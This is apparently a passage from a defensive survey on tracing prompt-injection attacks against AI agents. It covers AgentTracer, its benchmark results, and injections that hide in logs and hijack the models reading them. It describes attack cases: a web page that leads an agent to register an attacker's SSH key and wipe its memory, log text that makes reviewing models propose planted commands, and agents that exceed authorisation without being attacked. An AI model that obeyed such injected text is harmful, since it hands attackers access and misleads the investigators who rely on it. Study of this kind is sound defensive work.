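An attack on a local agent can be easier to rerun because the owner can keep the model file for years, whereas a company may change or withdraw a hosted model. To reproduce a run exactly, the owner also needs the full text that entered the context, the harness version that arranged it, the sampling settings and the random seed. The software that runs the model should be the same, and preferably the processor too, because processors may round numbers differently and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. The eight fields that Bindschaedler and colleagues define include fingerprints of the software and documents, which can confirm that the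 owner has the right files, but they don't include the sampling settings or the seed.

The replay also mustn't run the tools again, or it could send the security code to the stranger a second time. The harness should return the tool results from the log instead. This works until the agent writes a call that isn't in the log. After that, the investigator needs simulated tools.

An owner can avoid some of these problems by using the model to score the logged call instead of generating new output. The owner runs the model on the logged context and records the probability it assigns to that call, first with everything present and then with one tool result removed at a time. This is the same removal score that Jia and colleagues tested, applied to whole tool results. With ten tool results and a context of 4,000 tokens, the model has to process the context 11 times, which would take a Raspberry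 Pi about five minutes at the speed Liao and colleagues measured. Picking out one tool result from ten may be easier than finding the exact words, but none of these studies replayed a run on a local agent, so the accuracy of this method is unknown.

### How AgentTracer follows the attacker's intent

Yao and colleagues built AgentTracer for attacks whose steps share no data. In their example, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a web page and upload it to a GitHub repository. The page contains a hostile instruction. The agent does the user's task but also registers the attacker's SSH key, which can give its holder access to the repository. It then reads the received emails, verifies the GitHub account and clears its working memory.

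If the owner notices only that the memory is empty, investigators have no value to trace back, because the call that cleared it had no arguments. If the owner never learns about the key, the attacker keeps access.

AgentTracer works backwards from the event that the owner noticed:

1. **Cut the log.** It finds the matching tool call and keeps the part of the log between that call and the user request before it. If several calls match, it tries the newest first.
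2. **Build a graph.** The nodes are the user's request and the data that each successful call produced, such as a web page or a file. An arrow (*n*ᵢ, *o*, *n*ⱼ) means that the agent performed operation *o* because of *n*ᵢ and obtained *n*ⱼ. A language model works out the reason for each call from the reasoning that the agent wrote down before making it.
3. **Establish what the user allowed.** A language model turns the request into a list of steps, each with a permitted operation, target and conditions. A prepared knowledge base covering 11 kinds of operation adds the supporting steps that a user rarely mentions, such as finding a file before sending it.
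4. **Compare the calls with the list.** A call fits a step if its action, target and conditions are all acceptable. A call that fits none of the steps is "misaligned".
5. **Trace backwards.** Code follows the misaligned arrows back from the noticed event until there are no more. If the trail ends at content from outside, that content is the source, and the log line where it entered is the injection point. If the trail ends anywhere else, AgentTracer doesn't report an injection.

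The table applies these steps to the SSH key. The attacker's four calls follow Yao and colleagues' order, while the user's calls and the reasons are added for illustration.

| Call | Reason for the call | Fits the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the release page | User's request | Yes |
| Download the release | Release page | Yes |
| Register an SSH key | Release page | No |
| Read received emails | New key | No |
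| Upload the release | Downloaded file | Yes |
| Verify the GitHub account | Emails | No |
| Clear working memory | Verified account | No |

Investigators can trace the attack from the cleared memory back through the account, the emails and the key to the release page. The trace excludes the user's own calls, even though they are mixed in with the attacker's. The owner learns about the key and can revoke it.

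AgentTracer can also handle some context-dependent tasks. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the file may supply the payee and the amount but can't add new tasks. But in the earlier invoice example, a forged account number would count as a detail the user had allowed the file to supply, so AgentTracer would probably treat the payment as legitimate.

### How well AgentTracer works

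Yao and colleagues collected logs of successful attacks from the AgentDyn and InjecAgent benchmarks and marked the injection point and the attacker's calls by hand. They mixed these logs with five months of ordinary activity from a Codex coding environment, containing 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. An average attack had about three calls, so ordinary calls outnumbered the calls in an average attack by about 3,000 to one.

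| Measure | AgentDyn (300 attacks) | InjecAgent (300 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised as an injection | 98.67% | 96.00% |
| Correct injection point | 93.33% | 95.00% |
| Attacker's calls that it found | 89.24% | 91.25% |
| Reported calls that were the attacker's (path precision) | 91.11% | 96.00% |

On average, AgentTracer found the correct injection point for 94.17% of attacks, with a path precision of 93.56%. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it found 94% of the injection points, while five other tracing methods and two general-purpose agents each found between 40% and 76%. The researchers had to rebuild some of the competing methods from their published descriptions, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

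The ordinary activity may have added less difficulty to the test than the ratio suggests, because AgentTracer discards most of it in the first step. When a language model searched the whole history instead, accuracy fell only from 91% to 89%, though the search used 51% more tokens. The comparison with the user's request contributed more to accuracy, which fell to 64% when a model simply judged whether each call looked suspicious.

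The larger uncertainty is how often AgentTracer would wrongly identify a harmless document as the source of an attack. Every log in the main test contained a successful attack, and the researchers supplied the harmful event. They also checked 100 logs without attacks, but only up to the fourth step. AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links as misaligned. Another 25 links did depart from the user's request, although nobody had attacked the agent. In the larger set of runs that Yun and colleagues collected, agents broke the authorisation rules 23 times, and at least five of those runs contained no hostile text. An unauthorised action therefore doesn't prove that an injection occurred.

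Attacks that pass through an agent's memory have had less testing. Yao and colleagues tested 45 of them and found more than 85% of the injection points, but they consider the sample too small to generalise from.

These were also staged attacks, and real ones can take other routes. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, mentions an incident involving Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, in which an attacker added a prompt to a code editor extension telling the assistant to delete cloud storage and servers. The prompt arrived with the software, so an investigator who searched only the tool results would not have found its source. Shah doesn't describe the investigation. A full public account of an investigation into a real attack would be a valuable test of these methods.

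### When the log contains no reasoning

AgentTracer depends on written reasoning, which many small agents never produce. On a Raspberry Pi's processor, writing 100 tokens of reasoning before each of ten calls adds about two minutes to a task, which is a good reason to turn reasoning off. When Yao and colleagues replaced AgentTracer's graph with one that only connected the calls in time order, its accuracy at finding the injection point fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of the attacker's calls it found fell from 90% to 59%. They expect a similar loss for agents that keep no record of their reasoning.

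Agent Flight Recorder deliberately leaves reasoning out of its log. Besides the legal and privacy concerns mentioned earlier, Bindschaedler and colleagues object that reasoning varies between models and versions. The log is good evidence of what an agent did, but it lacks the reasoning that AgentTracer uses to work out why.

If a local agent already writes out its reasoning, the text seems worth keeping. The 1,000 tokens in this example take up about 4 KB per task, or 0.3 GB a year at 200 tasks a day. The owner could delete them on the same schedule as the full tool results. The reasoning may not show the real cause of a call, because it is only the model's account of itself. Yao and colleagues reduce this problem by checking that account against the calls that ran.

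A less demanding option is to have the agent list the inputs it relied on, using short labels such as "in-3". Yun and colleagues asked agents in AgentDojo's banking suite to do this. In a small side experiment, four attacks succeeded, and each time the agent left the hostile record off its list when it took the first harmful action. The researchers had also prepared an attack with instructions to credit a harmless source, but the conditions for delivering it never arose in 214 runs. The list can help an investigator decide where to look, but a document's absence from it doesn't show that the document was harmless.

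The labels also need a table that connects each one to a log entry. Yun and colleagues withheld this table from two language models in 28 cases where the answer depended on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 of them and was right in 22, but an investigator couldn't have told the correct guesses from the four mistakes. With the table, it gave a correct and supported answer in 24 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels handled all 64 cases in the study correctly, including those where the right answer was "insufficient evidence".

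### When the log attacks its reader

If an owner asks a language model to work out what happened from the log, the hostile text preserved for investigators can hijack that model too. This is a particular risk if the owner asks the hijacked agent to examine its own log, because the same injection has already worked on it.

Shah tested this danger with cloud logs. An attacker can often write to such a log without special access, because many programs copy a user's input into their error messages. Eight models read logs containing 32 different injections, with five attempts at each. The models could propose commands, but the test software blocked them from running. The table shows how often a model's first dangerous command was exactly the one the attacker had planted.

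| Model | Allowed to fix problems | Told not to carry out fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

One sentence in the prompt therefore prevented almost all the attacks on seven of the models, though not on Llama. Llama also proposed dangerous commands in 44% of its attempts on harmless logs, so it would be unsafe in this role even without an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never repeated the planted command, but it proposed other dangerous commands in 19.4% of attempts. None of the models tested was small enough for a phone.

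Filters gave almost no warning. Of the 32 injections, Microsoft's filter and ProtectAI's detector each caught one, and Google's filter caught none. Amazon's filter didn't examine tool results. Shah reports that the filters recognised the same attacks when the surrounding log format was absent, so the timestamps and error codes seem to have hidden the attacks.

A model without tools can still mislead the investigator. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studied assistants that help security teams read logs. It used one model, GPT-4o-mini, and synthetic log entries, 120 of which contained attacks in each test. The table shows how often an injection changed the assistant's answer in the attacker's favour, averaged over four kinds of injection.

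| Defence | Classifying an entry | Summarising it | Recommending a response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 27% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Marked fields, with suspicious phrases removed | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13% |
| Marked fields, with a fixed choice of answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

Summaries, which an owner is most likely to ask for, were the most vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of the log affected 96% of summaries with no defence and 38% when answers were limited to a fixed set. The affected summaries usually left out the attack or played it down rather than calling it harmless, so a reader would have no reason to check. Forged notes from an administrator changed 68% of classifications when there was no defence, but plain commands to ignore earlier instructions never changed any.

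Police investigators face the same problem with seized devices, where the suspect may have written much of the evidence. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) planted text that changed a model's reported conclusion, made it write files to the investigator's computer and caused network traffic that could alert a suspect. Some text, such as white letters on a white page, can reach the model without the investigator seeing it.

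An owner can reduce these risks by first using code, without a model, to search for the recipient's address and list every write call after the suspicious document. If a model then reads the log, it should run without tools or network access, ideally on a separate computer, so that the worst result is a wrong answer. The owner should ask it for the number of the log entry behind each finding, then use code to check that the entry exists and contains the relevant value. This check can catch an invented source but not an attack that the model left out, so the owner still has to compare the model's findings with the full list of write calls.
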